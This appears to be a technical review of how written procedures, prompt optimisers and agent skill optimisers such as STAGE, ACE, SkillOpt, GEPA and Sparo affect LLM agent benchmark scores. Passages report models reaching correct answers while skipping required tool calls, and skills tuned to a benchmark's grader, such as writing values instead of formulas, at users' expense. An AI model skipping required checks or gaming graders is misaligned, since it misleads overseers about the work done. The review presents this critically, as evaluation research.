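Luo and colleagues built STAGE, a system that gives each task a prompt containing only the relevant part of the policy. A prompt for a theft claim, for example, leaves out the water-damage branch. Before any case arrives, a model helps turn the policy into a graph of small tasks, which the developers check and then freeze. A shared memory carries facts from one task to the next, and ordinary code chooses the next task from those the graph permits.

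Luo and colleagues then undid parts of this design but kept the graph fixed. In one version, every task's prompt contained the whole policy. In another, the prompts stayed short but the model could choose any task in the graph next. The table gives the percentage of cases that each version solved in all three runs.

| Workflow and model | One agent, whole policy | Separate tasks, whole policy in each | Separate tasks, model chooses the next | STAGE |
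|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 92.5 |
| Telecoms, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 72.5 |
| Bank disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Bank disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 90.0 |

Putting the whole policy back into every prompt lowered scores by 22.5 to 74 points. For Haiku, dividing the work into tasks helped only when the text was divided too. This is strong evidence that irrelevant instructions hurt these models' performance, though distraction may not be the only cause. The whole policy also describes the other tasks, so a model may start on work that belongs to a later step.

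Luo and colleagues deliberately chose inexpensive models, and a stronger model might handle the full text better. Compound systems with a separate prompt for each module, and skills that an agent loads only when needed, avoid some of the same clutter.

### Advice that the model can ignore

The claims prompt can state that a senior handler must approve large offers, but the model can still make one without approval. A program can withhold the offer tool until the handler approves.

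Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, most directly compared the two ways of delivering a procedure. They used *SOP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of more than 2,000 tasks with written business procedures and simulated tools. In one condition, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server sent the same procedure one step at a time, releasing each new step only after the model had reported the result of the previous one. The experiment covered four open models and 15,475 trials. The table's figures are percentages, except for the last column, which is in percentage points.

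| Model | Followed the procedure, whole prompt | Followed it, step by step | Followed it and answered correctly, whole prompt | Followed it and answered correctly, step by step | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 | 95 | 61.0 | 67.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 97 | 78.6 | 79.0 | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92 | 99 | 84.8 | 82.0 | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 | 99 | 85.5 | 83.8 | −3.8 |

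Every model followed the procedure more often when given it in steps. Only Ministral, by far the smallest, gave more correct answers, and that gain was small enough to be due to chance. The three larger models gave fewer correct answers, partly because they could no longer reach the right answer by a shortcut.

Shortcuts were most common in a procedure for checking business customers. When given the whole prompt at once, Kimi got 71 of 90 cases right, but in 34 of those 71 it called fewer than half of the required tools. When given one step at a time, it got 54 right and took no such shortcuts. An insurer that has to prove it checked every claim would prefer the step-by-step approach, even though the whole prompt produced more correct answers.

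The measure of procedure-following is lenient, though. A model passed if it called at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the step-by-step version did worse than the whole prompt for GLM (84 against 87 per cent) and Kimi (83 against 89). They think no strict version of the measure is reliable here, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs. The step-by-step version also had some advantages besides its format. It added general guidance to each step, and Schabert and Peters had corrected the procedures using records of step-by-step runs on the same tasks they later used for the test.

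Enforcement seems to matter most when something goes wrong. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, introduced JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. An agent scores zero on a conversation if it misses a tool call, adds one or makes them in the wrong order. These are GPT-4o's scores, out of 1:

| Situation | Whole prompt | Step by step |
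|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer can't supply required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

With the whole procedure in its prompt, the agent often carried on after a failure. In the claims example, it might value the loss even though the policy lookup at step 2 had returned an error. The step-by-step agent could use only the current step's tools, so it had fewer ways to carry on. That restriction may explain as much of the improvement as the shorter text does. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may handle failed tools better.

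### When the whole procedure helps

Showing a model only one step at a time can make it perform worse. Schabert and Peters' server sent the steps in a fixed sequence, so the model couldn't look ahead to where a decision would lead. Averaged over the four models, the share of cases where the model followed the procedure and answered correctly rose by 39.8 percentage points on detecting fake web traffic, where the whole prompt had worked badly. It fell by 21.6 points on classifying videos and by 14.0 on one version of a task about abuse of referral schemes. The procedures for these last two tasks are decision trees.

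In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for putting a whole procedure in one prompt. They wrote three procedures as flowcharts, including one for insurance claims with 55 nodes, and tested two versions of an agent. One version had the entire flowchart in its prompt. The other used LangGraph, a popular framework, to supply the instructions for one node at a time, with an extra model call to choose the branch at each decision. Both versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each handled 200 simulated conversations per procedure.

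| Procedure | Failures, whole prompt | Failures, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 nodes) | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Technical support (14 nodes) | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims (55 nodes) | 5.0% | 17.0% |

On insurance claims, many of LangGraph's failures began when it chose the wrong branch at a decision point. If it misclassified a claim at the start, it asked the wrong questions and assessed the wrong cover. The agent with the whole flowchart could refer to the entire conversation.

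Claude Sonnet also judged the conversations, and it could have favoured text that it had written more freely. Dennis and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1. Of 15 comparisons, 11 significantly favoured the whole prompt and none favoured LangGraph. But both judges assessed only the conversations, and judge models can be lenient. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a judge model marked 66 per cent of answers as satisfying all ten instructions, while a program marked only 21 per cent. Leniency would probably affect both versions of the agent, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the failure rates.

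These results conflict less than they seem to, because the systems choose branches differently. Code chose the next step in STAGE and JourneyBench, while a model call chose it in the LangGraph version. When Luo and colleagues let the model choose, STAGE's score fell by 12 to 56 points. On SOP-Bench's referral-abuse task, where Schabert and Peters' fixed sequence did badly, STAGE beat a single agent with each of the four models. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and wording. It suggests that dividing a procedure works well if code can pick the next step from a clear result, such as "theft" or "policy expired", and badly if the choice depends on the whole conversation.

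Either approach can also be the more expensive one. In Dennis and colleagues' study, the whole prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation as LangGraph, because every call included the full flowchart. In Schabert and Peters' study, the step-by-step version cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as the whole prompt, because each new step sent the growing conversation again. They didn't use prompt caching, which would have reduced the difference.

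### Rules that a rewrite erases

Suppose an optimiser has learned from earlier failures that stolen bicycles have a separate value limit. It then rewrites the whole prompt to fix a fault in the water-damage branch. The new prompt may handle leaks better but omit the bicycle limit.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. An agent working on AppWorld, the benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps, kept notes and rewrote all of them after each task. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without notes. The paper calls this context collapse.

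Their own method, ACE, stores its advice as separate items. Each item has an identifier, a short piece of content (such as a strategy or a common mistake) and counters that record how often it helped or harmed. Learning from a task takes three model roles and some ordinary code:

1. The Generator attempts the task and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons from it.
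3. The Curator turns the lessons into a small set of new or revised items.
4. Code merges these into the existing list and leaves every other item as it was. From time to time, it also removes items that are nearly identical.

A lesson about leaks would become a new item, and the item about bicycles would stay in place. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, the agent averaged 53.3 without ACE, 56.9 with a version of ACE that rewrote everything, and 70.3 with a version that updated individual items. Most of the gain therefore came from the way ACE stored its lessons. In a separate test on all of AppWorld, ACE averaged 59.4, GEPA 46.4, and the original agent 42.4.

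Collapse is a fault of the optimiser, not of flat prompts in general. GEPA also rewrites a module's whole prompt, but it keeps earlier candidates and chooses between them by validation score, so it wouldn't select a disastrous rewrite. A smaller loss is harder to catch. If only one claim in 500 involves a bicycle, a validation set of 300 may contain none, so losing the instruction for bicycle claims might not lower the score.

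ACE's success is also evidence against the idea that shorter prompts are always better, since its advice more than doubled the text the agent received. Zhang and colleagues think such detail suits agents and specialised fields, while HotpotQA often needs only brief instructions. ACE also depends on reliable feedback. When it learned while labelling financial reports without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent.

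### Finding the step that failed

If the claims agent makes a wrong offer, a score of 0 doesn't show whether it misread the policy at step 2 or subtracted incorrectly at step 10. Checks at several stages can narrow down where the error occurred.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* used three checks on code for setting up cloud services: whether the code was valid, whether the system could plan the set-up, and whether the result met the user's policy. Letting GPT-4o retry after errors raised its overall success rate from 70.4 to 84.4 per cent. Failures fell from 27 to 8 at the first check and from 19 to 7 at the second, but rose from 9 to 14 at the policy check because more programs reached it. Adding the policy's text to the prompt reduced policy failures to three, so most had come from missing information.

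Records of individual steps can also show how to fix a procedure. In a pilot by Schabert and Peters, delivering the prompt step by step scored 14 points lower on customer service than delivering it whole. The records showed that the gap came from two steps that decided whether a case was resolved or needed escalation. The model tested for escalation first and so never reached the other option. An optimiser agent reversed the order within a minute, which cut the gap to four points.

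Even with a flat prompt, a developer can find out which step failed by logging every tool call and asking the model to report each step. GEPA and TextGrad already use more than the final score. The difficulty comes from the feedback the optimiser receives, so better feedback can fix it without dividing the prompt.

### Structure inside a single prompt

A single prompt can also have parts that an optimiser edits separately. Sharma and Henley's Modular Prompt Optimization (MPO) divides a prompt into five fixed sections: the model's role, the context, the task details, the constraints and the output format. A critic model suggests improvements to each section in turn, and a further step removes repetition.

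With Llama 3 8B, MPO raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 75.0 to 79.1 per cent, while TextGrad reached 75.6. On MMLU, MPO raised accuracy from 57.2 to 61.5 per cent, while TextGrad lowered it slightly. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, so these results show little about procedures. MPO would also put both branches of the claims procedure in its "task details" section, where an edit to one branch could still damage the other.

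*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the prompt by step instead, and attaches rules to each step. It records which training examples each edit fixed and which it broke. An optimiser model uses this record to choose which step to change next, then writes the change in a separate request.

In one run on a task that involved sorting words alphabetically, an edit made the sorting more reliable but broke four correct answers, some of which then had misplaced commas or line breaks. In response, SEPO added a formatting rule to the output step. This fixed 17 examples, broke six and raised the training score from 20 to 31.

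Ma and colleagues compared the methods on 14 tasks, limiting every search to 2,000 scored answers. The first two columns of figures show average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Prompt length with Llama, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 49.1 | 57.1 | – |
| MPO | 58.6 | 68.5 | 416 |
| GEPA | 58.8 | 71.1 | 1,324 |
| SEPO | 61.9 | 73.3 | 236 |

SEPO's lead over GEPA is modest, and with Llama more than two-fifths of it comes from word sorting alone. Ma and colleagues also tested SEPO with parts removed on five of the tasks. Without the request that chooses which step to change, accuracy fell by 3.1 points and the prompts doubled in length. Without the record of what earlier edits had fixed and broken, accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The largest loss, 4.7 points, came from keeping only the best prompt instead of a varied pool, a feature SEPO shares with GEPA.

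SEPO's edits are less strictly local than ACE's because the optimiser model still writes out the whole prompt each time, and code then works out what changed. All 14 tasks need only a single answer from the model, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for agents that use tools over many steps.

### What better wording can't fix

MPO, SEPO and ACE all make it easier to revise one part of a long text without damaging the rest. SkillOpt, an optimiser covered in the next section, has also succeeded with a skill kept in a single document. The risk of erasing good rules is therefore a reason to choose a careful optimiser, but it doesn't by itself justify abandoning the flat prompt.

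Some apparent limits of a single block of instructions come from how the procedure is written. Schabert and Peters rewrote SOP-Bench's procedures to name the tool for each step, give exact thresholds for decisions and spell out unusual cases. With the whole procedure still in one prompt, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61 to 83 per cent. Sending the rewritten procedure one step at a time gave 78 per cent. Clearer writing mattered much more than how the procedure was delivered, although the model got some of the extra correct answers by skipping the tools.

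Other limits come from the model and shrink as models improve. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 completed 43 per cent of a set of office tasks in 2024, while Claude Fable 5 completed 98 per cent in June 2026. Unintended harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26 to 1.9 per cent of tasks. These tasks don't test long written procedures, but the improvement suggests that results from older or cheaper models overstate the difficulties a current frontier model would have.

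A single block of instructions has two limits of its own. It includes every branch on every call, and it can't guarantee that the model makes a required check. A stronger model may make both matter less, but if it missed the approval rule on just 1 per cent of large claims, an insurer with 10,000 such claims a year would make about 100 unapproved offers. A few lines of code would prevent these by blocking each offer until it is approved, and the rest of the procedure could stay in one prompt.

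## How are written skills optimised?

The insurer in the last section could move its claims procedure out of the prompt and into a skill. An optimiser can then improve the skill much as it would a prompt. But a skill can have several parts, so some optimisers choose where to put each piece of advice as well as how to word it.

### The skill format

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described its format for agent skills in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md and, if needed, other files. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGrad*, divide the contents into three layers according to when the agent reads them:

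- **The description** is a short header in SKILL.md. The agent always sees it and uses it to decide whether the skill is relevant.
- **The body** is the rest of SKILL.md. The agent loads it once it has decided to use the skill.
- **The resources** are additional files, such as scripts, long procedures and worked examples. The agent opens them only when a task calls for them.

For the insurer, the description might be "Handles home insurance claims for theft and water damage". The body would contain the steps common to all claims, and each branch would have its own file, so an agent handling a theft would not need to read about water damage. However, narrow details in the body may distract the agent on other tasks, and the agent may miss an essential step if it is in a separate file.

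### How SkillOpt edits a skill

SkillOpt, which Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) introduced in May, doesn't use these layers. It optimises a single document, with controls borrowed from the training of neural networks. With the default settings, each round works like this:

1. The target model attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill. SkillOpt records its actions, answers and scores.
2. An optimiser model studies the failures in groups of eight, looking for mistakes that recur. It studies the successes separately, looking for habits worth writing down.
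3. Each analysis proposes edits that add, replace or delete a particular passage. The optimiser model merges overlapping proposals and gives priority to those that fix failures.
4. It ranks the merged edits and keeps at most four. This cap falls to two as the search goes on.
5. SkillOpt applies the edits and scores the new skill on the validation set. The new skill replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher.
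6. If it doesn't, SkillOpt records the rejected edits and the change in score. The optimiser model sees this record for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the training tasks), so it can avoid repeating them.

The search lasts four epochs. From the second onwards, SkillOpt ends each epoch by running the same 20 training tasks with the current skill and with the skill from the end of the previous epoch. It gives the optimiser model the tasks that improved, got worse or kept failing, and the model writes general guidance into a part of the document that ordinary edits can't change. The optimiser model also keeps notes on which kinds of edit tend to work, but the target model never receives them.

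Unlike GEPA, SkillOpt has no pool of candidates to return to, so it relies on small edits and the validation check to avoid losing good rules.

### The 52 comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks in plain chat. They also tested GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks inside two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations. These are the results for GPT-5.5 in plain chat:

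| Benchmark | No skill | Expert's skill | TextGrad | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (trivia with search results) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 41.8 | 72.9 | 41.1 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 42.0 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA (images of documents) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (research-level maths) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 49.2 | 43.2 | 66.9 |
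| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 83.6 | 91.8 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 95.5 |
| Average | 58.8 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

SkillOpt scored almost nine points higher than GEPA on average, though more than two-fifths of that lead came from the maths benchmark. GEPA did no better on average than a skill written by an expert.

The size of SkillOpt's lead is uncertain. Its scores of 80.7 on SpreadsheetBench and 66.9 on maths match the best results from the paper's trials of different settings. The default settings gave 77.5 and 61.3, which still beat GEPA.

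Shang, Ge and Guo (2026), in *GraphSkillAA*, tested the published GPT-5.5 skills three times on the original test questions, and the average scores were all lower than the published ones: 82.6 on SearchQA, 51.1 on maths and 89.7 on DocVQA. With these figures, SkillOpt would no longer come first on any of the three, although its rivals' scores might also fall in a retest. SkillOpt also had mixed results in Giummarra and colleagues' experiments, where it lost points on HotpotQA.

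### What produces SkillOpt's gains?

Yang and colleagues removed parts of SkillOpt to see how much each contributed, with GPT-5.5 as both target and optimiser.

| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMathematicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No cap on the number of edits | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| No record of rejected edits | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No notes for the optimiser | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |
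| No notes and no guidance between epochs | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

The guidance between epochs seems to matter a great deal on SpreadsheetBench, where the score fell by 22.5 points without both the guidance and the notes. Most of the other differences are small. The paper reports two maths scores for the default cap of four edits, 61.3 and 56.5, so gaps of a few points on that benchmark may be due to chance. All of these versions kept the validation check, so its contribution is unmeasured.

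The finished skills contained between 379 and 1,995 tokens, and each resulted from only one to four accepted updates. In plain chat, SkillOpt puts the whole skill at the start of the model's instructions on every call, so the skill is effectively a flat prompt. SkillOpt's lead over GEPA must therefore come from how it edits and tests the text, or from how much it searches, rather than from dividing a procedure into modules or loading parts of it on demand. The six GPT-5.5 searches used about 527 million tokens in total. GEPA used 86 million on the six benchmarks in Dumitrescu and colleagues' cost comparison, but the tasks were different.

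Some of the gain also comes from learning a benchmark's conventions. The SpreadsheetBench skill has an instruction to write calculated values into cells, even if the request mentions a formula, because the grader reads only the values. A user who wanted a working formula would be worse off. The maths skill has advice to choose the strongest statement that can be justified. This helps on a multiple-choice test that asks for the strongest true theorem, but it won't help with a proof.

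### Moving a skill to another model or agent

Yang and colleagues also applied finished skills to new settings without optimising them further. The last column shows the score of a skill optimised directly for the new setting.

| Skill moved from → to | Benchmark | No skill | Moved skill | Skill made for the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4 mini | SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
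| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4 nano | SpreadsheetBench | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| Codex → Claude Code | SpreadsheetBench | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Claude Code → Codex | SpreadsheetBench | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Codex → Claude Code | LiveMathematicianBench | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code → Codex | LiveMathematicianBench | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

Every skill helped when transferred, but the gains varied widely. Spreadsheet skills transferred well between the two coding agents, both running GPT-5.5, probably because the rules about workbooks and the grader applied in both. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, gained only three points from a skill written for GPT-5.4, compared with 19 from a skill written for nano itself. Transferring a skill from one set of olympiad maths problems to another raised scores by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

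### Skills without labelled tasks

SkillOpt needs training tasks that a program can score. *Prompt2Skill* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from just a description of the task, such as a request for a model that answers questions about a passage. An agent searches public datasets for similar tasks, converts them to the right format and generates more if necessary.

Prompt2Skill also has a stricter test for edits. It runs the old and new skills on a fresh batch of tasks, and counts the w tasks that only the new skill solves and the l tasks that only the old one solves. It accepts the new skill if w is larger than l and

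(w − l − 1) / √(w + l) ≥ 1.

A new skill with twelve wins and six losses scores 5/√18, or about 1.18, which is enough to pass. One with ten wins and seven losses scores 0.49 and fails, though SkillOpt's rule would accept it. The test isn't very demanding. If the old and new skills had different outcomes on 18 tasks, a new skill that was no better than the old one would still pass about 12 per cent of the time.

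Ni and colleagues gave both methods the same practice tasks, starting skill and limit of 7,400 scored attempts, with Qwen3 8B as the target model. On SearchQA, Prompt2Skill scored 48.7 per cent and SkillOpt scored 45.8. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, they scored 82.5 and 81.3 per cent respectively. The methods differ in other ways, so the test for edits may explain only part of Prompt2Skill's modest lead.

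*Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (Peng, Yang et al., 2026) uses real tasks but no correct answers. The method runs several versions of a skill on the same tasks, and a judge model compares each result with the current skill's. Another model, which doesn't see the judge's verdicts, lists how the agent's behaviour differed. The method then identifies behaviours that tend to accompany wins and writes a new skill around them. If the judge consistently prefers thorough-looking answers that are wrong, the new skill will lead the agent to produce them.

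### Deciding where advice belongs

Trace2Skill, published in March 2026, produces a skill folder from records of an agent's work. It uses a model to extract lessons from each run, then merges them in stages. It doesn't rerun the agent with the merged skill before finishing, so it can't detect whether a lesson does harm. In Yang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5, it averaged 71.3, slightly below GEPA.

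SkillGrad reruns the agent after every update and edits all three layers of the skill. It works through 40 tasks that the agent failed with the starting skill, in batches of four. A model diagnoses each new failure. If the agent now succeeds, the model compares the success with the earlier failure to find what changed. SkillGrad also keeps a memory of problems that recur across batches. An editing model then revises the skill, putting broadly useful advice in the body and long procedures or rare cases in separate files.

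Wang and colleagues tested it on 120 spreadsheet tasks, starting from skills that a model had written or they had downloaded. EvoSkill, another method in the comparison, revises skill folders after failures and chooses between versions by validation score. The figures for the three optimisers are averages over three runs.

| Starting skill and model | No skill | Starting skill | Trace2Skill | EvoSkill | SkillGrad |
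|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| Downloaded, GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 69.4 |
| Model-written, GPT-4.1 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 54.2 |
| Downloaded, GPT-4.1 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 45.8 |

Both starting skills made the agent worse, so part of SkillGrad's gain comes from repairing bad advice. SkillGrad has no validation check and returns the skill after ten updates. In one run, three further updates lowered the score from 72.5 to 70.0.

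With GPT-5.4, the agent opened one of SkillGrad's separate files in 72 per cent of test runs, so it did use them. But the contribution of the layers is unknown, because Wang and colleagues didn't test the same advice in a single document. The memory contributed about seven points and the lessons from successes about four.

### Rules that can be tested and reverted separately

GraphSkillAA stores a skill as a graph. Each node is a rule with separate fields for when to use it, how to use it and what to avoid. A link means that one rule must come before another, strengthens it or often accompanies it. In a claims skill, the rule for valuing stolen items might link to the rule for subtracting the customer's share.

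The target model reports which rules and links it used on each task. After a failure, an optimiser model compares that report with those from successes on similar tasks and looks for the specific field or link at fault. The optimiser leaves the skill unchanged if the skill was right and the target model made a mistake in following it, or if the evidence is unclear.

GraphSkillAA tests each group of related edits on the tasks they are likely to affect. It keeps the group only if the edits fix more tasks than they break or leave unfixed. It then combines the groups it kept and tests the whole graph on all the training tasks. If more answers got worse than better, it restores the previous graph.

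Shang and colleagues began with SkillOpt's finished document and had a model convert it into a graph. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Version | SearchQA | LiveMathematicianBench | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt's document | 72.5 | 42.2 | 87.7 |
| The same advice as a graph | 75.0 | 44.2 | 88.0 |
| Graph, with the model reporting its use of rules | 76.2 | 51.3 | 88.2 |
| Graph after further optimisation | 81.5 | 66.7 | 91.2 |

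Converting the document into a graph helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from later edits, which took two to four times as many tokens as SkillOpt's own search, and nobody gave SkillOpt an equally long second search. There is better evidence that finding the right field to edit helps. When Shang and colleagues redirected edits to random fields or links of a suitable type, test scores fell by 3.2, 6.0 and 1.5 points.

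GraphSkillAA includes the whole graph in every call, so the graph doesn't reduce what the model has to read. Showing only the six rules that best matched the question lowered scores by an average of 7.8 points across two models. In these experiments, structure was still useful for editing a skill.

### Sparo edits the prompt, the skills and the routing

Sparo, which Shou, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in September in *Beyond Prompt or Skill?*, does load skills selectively. Its main prompt applies to every task, and a router adds a few skills from a library. Each skill comes with examples of when to use it and when not to. The router measures how similar the task is to the closest example for using the skill (s⁺), to the closest example against using it (s⁻) and to the skill's description (s_d). It computes

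score = 0.55 s⁺ + 0.25 s_d − 0.40 s⁻

and selects the skills with the highest scores. Suppose a theft claim has similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 to the theft skill, in the order s⁺, s⁻, s_d. The score is 0.44 + 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.55. If its similarities to the water-damage skill are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, that skill scores about −0.02.

When a task fails, the fault may lie in the main prompt, in a skill or in the router's choice. Sparo finds out by trying temporary repairs. It rewrites the main prompt, revises or adds a skill, and adds or removes one of the router's selections, changing one thing at a time. If φ_c is the largest improvement from repairing component c, Sparo assigns that component a share of responsibility

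P(c) = exp(φ_c/τ) / Σ exp(φ_j/τ), summed over the three components.

If a new skill is the only change that turns a wrong answer into a right one, φ is 1 for skills and 0 for the other two components. With τ = 0.5, skills get 79 per cent of the responsibility. Sparo averages these shares over several examples and uses them as probabilities when choosing which component to edit. GEPA's selection method then determines which versions of the program to keep.

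Shou and colleagues tested five open models on five benchmarks, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B to write the edits. Sparo scored highest in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, and beat the best competitor by 4.4 points on average. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest target models.

| Benchmark | Model | GEPA | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill | Sparo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
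| FinQA (financial reports) | Qwen3.5-4B | 35.6 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 47.9 |
| | Gemma4-31B | 53.6 | 41.0 | 49.8 | 58.0 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | Qwen3.5-4B | 28.0 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| | Gemma4-31B | 92.0 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| ProofWriter (logical deduction) | Qwen3.5-4B | 54.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 84.7 |
| | Gemma4-31B | 88.8 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 96.0 |

These experiments also compared SkillOpt with GEPA. SkillOpt scored higher in 16 of the 25 combinations, GEPA in eight, and they tied in one. SkillOpt still looks better overall, but less consistently than in its own paper, where it won every comparison.

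Without the router, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 69.0 to 49.7 on CLUTRR and from 84.7 to 75.5 on ProofWriter. This is evidence that selective loading can help, at least for a small model. Randomly choosing which component to edit gave 41.0 on CLUTRR, so the temporary repairs seem valuable too.

The CLUTRR results are fragile, though. Changing the three weights in the router's formula lowered the score to between 40.8 and 57.1. Either the router needs careful tuning or scores vary a lot between searches. However, Sparo beat GEPA on all five tasks in each of three repeated trials with this model. Every method had 12 optimisation steps, but Sparo's steps included extra runs to test its repairs, so the methods didn't use equal amounts of compute.

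### Longer runs without more success

Most of the evidence so far comes from short tasks. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether the gains extend to long ones. It tests GEPA, SkillOpt and a similar method, SkillAdam, on software tasks, customer service and business workflows, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna as the target models. Every main search started from the same handwritten skill, which told the agent to check its work fully before saying it had finished.

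Sixteen searches each produced a new skill. On average, these skills raised the success rate by 0.1 points over the original and made the agent read about 16 per cent more input tokens. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt's skill gained 2.7 points on customer service but lost 3.3 on business workflows and 11.1 on software tasks, where the test set had only 18 tasks.

The searches had shown gains on validation sets of at most 30 tasks. To see how much of these gains could be luck, Zhou and colleagues simulated each optimiser's acceptance rule with candidates identical to the original skill. With DeepSeek, these unchanged candidates matched or exceeded the gains of SkillOpt and GEPA in 56 to 94 per cent of simulations. This was partly because each search happened to measure its gain against the original skill's worst validation run. Luck would rarely have produced the customer-service gains from a typical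 starting score, but those gains didn't carry over reliably to the test either.

Zhou and colleagues call their method bipartite attribution, or BiPA. It traces the extra tokens with a graph that links each turn (one request to the model) to every piece of text the model read in that turn. The agent sends the whole conversation again each time. If the fixed instructions contain F tokens and the conversation grows by h tokens per turn, a task with R turns uses

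X = R·F + h·R(R − 1)/2

input tokens. With F = 5,000 and h = 1,000, 20 turns use 290,000 tokens and 22 turns use 341,000. Ten per cent more turns therefore cost almost 18 per cent more tokens. In the recorded runs, the increase was usually 14 to 16 per cent. Prompt caching would make the repeated text cheaper.

For the DeepSeek skills, extra turns accounted for 73 per cent of the increase and the longer skill text for 21 per cent. The optimisers had added 337 rules in the edits that Zhou and colleagues examined. Half instructed the agent to check its work, some instructed it to make changes one at a time, and none instructed it to read less. On business workflows, the agent combined 56 per cent of its changes with others in the same turn under the original skill, but almost never did so under the optimised skills. Making changes separately can prevent them from overwriting each other, so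 the extra turns weren't all waste.

This seriously challenges claims that skill optimisers work on any task. However, all but one of the SkillOpt searches made a single pass through the training tasks instead of four. They therefore left out the guidance between epochs, the part of SkillOpt that had mattered most in Yang and colleagues' SpreadsheetBench experiment.

The original skill was also already good. When Zhou and colleagues started from the words "Solve the task", SkillOpt raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate on business workflows from 25.0 to 43.3 per cent and GEPA raised it to 44.4 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the handwritten skill. On customer service, neither optimiser improved on the three-word version.

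Zhou and colleagues recommend penalising each edit for the turns it adds, showing the optimiser model how many turns its earlier rules added, and encouraging it to delete and merge rules. They also suggest accepting an edit only if it wins again in a second validation run. In simulations, this second run reduced the share of useless edits accepted from 24–41 per cent to 6–17 per cent, while keeping 55–94 per cent of the edits that really solved two more validation tasks.

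## Does splitting a procedure into separate skills help?

Splitting a long procedure into skills can greatly reduce the text an agent has to process, but there is much less evidence that it makes a capable model more accurate. Many studies don't isolate the effect of splitting because they compare an agent that has skills with one that has none. The agent with skills also has more information, which might have helped just as much in a single prompt.

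### Skills compared with nothing

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a large comparison of this kind. The latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Human contributors supplied the skills for each task, and a program checks the result. Eighteen pairings of a model with an agent program attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

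The skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 points (GLM 5.1). The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering, and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues think skills add less in fields that models already know well.

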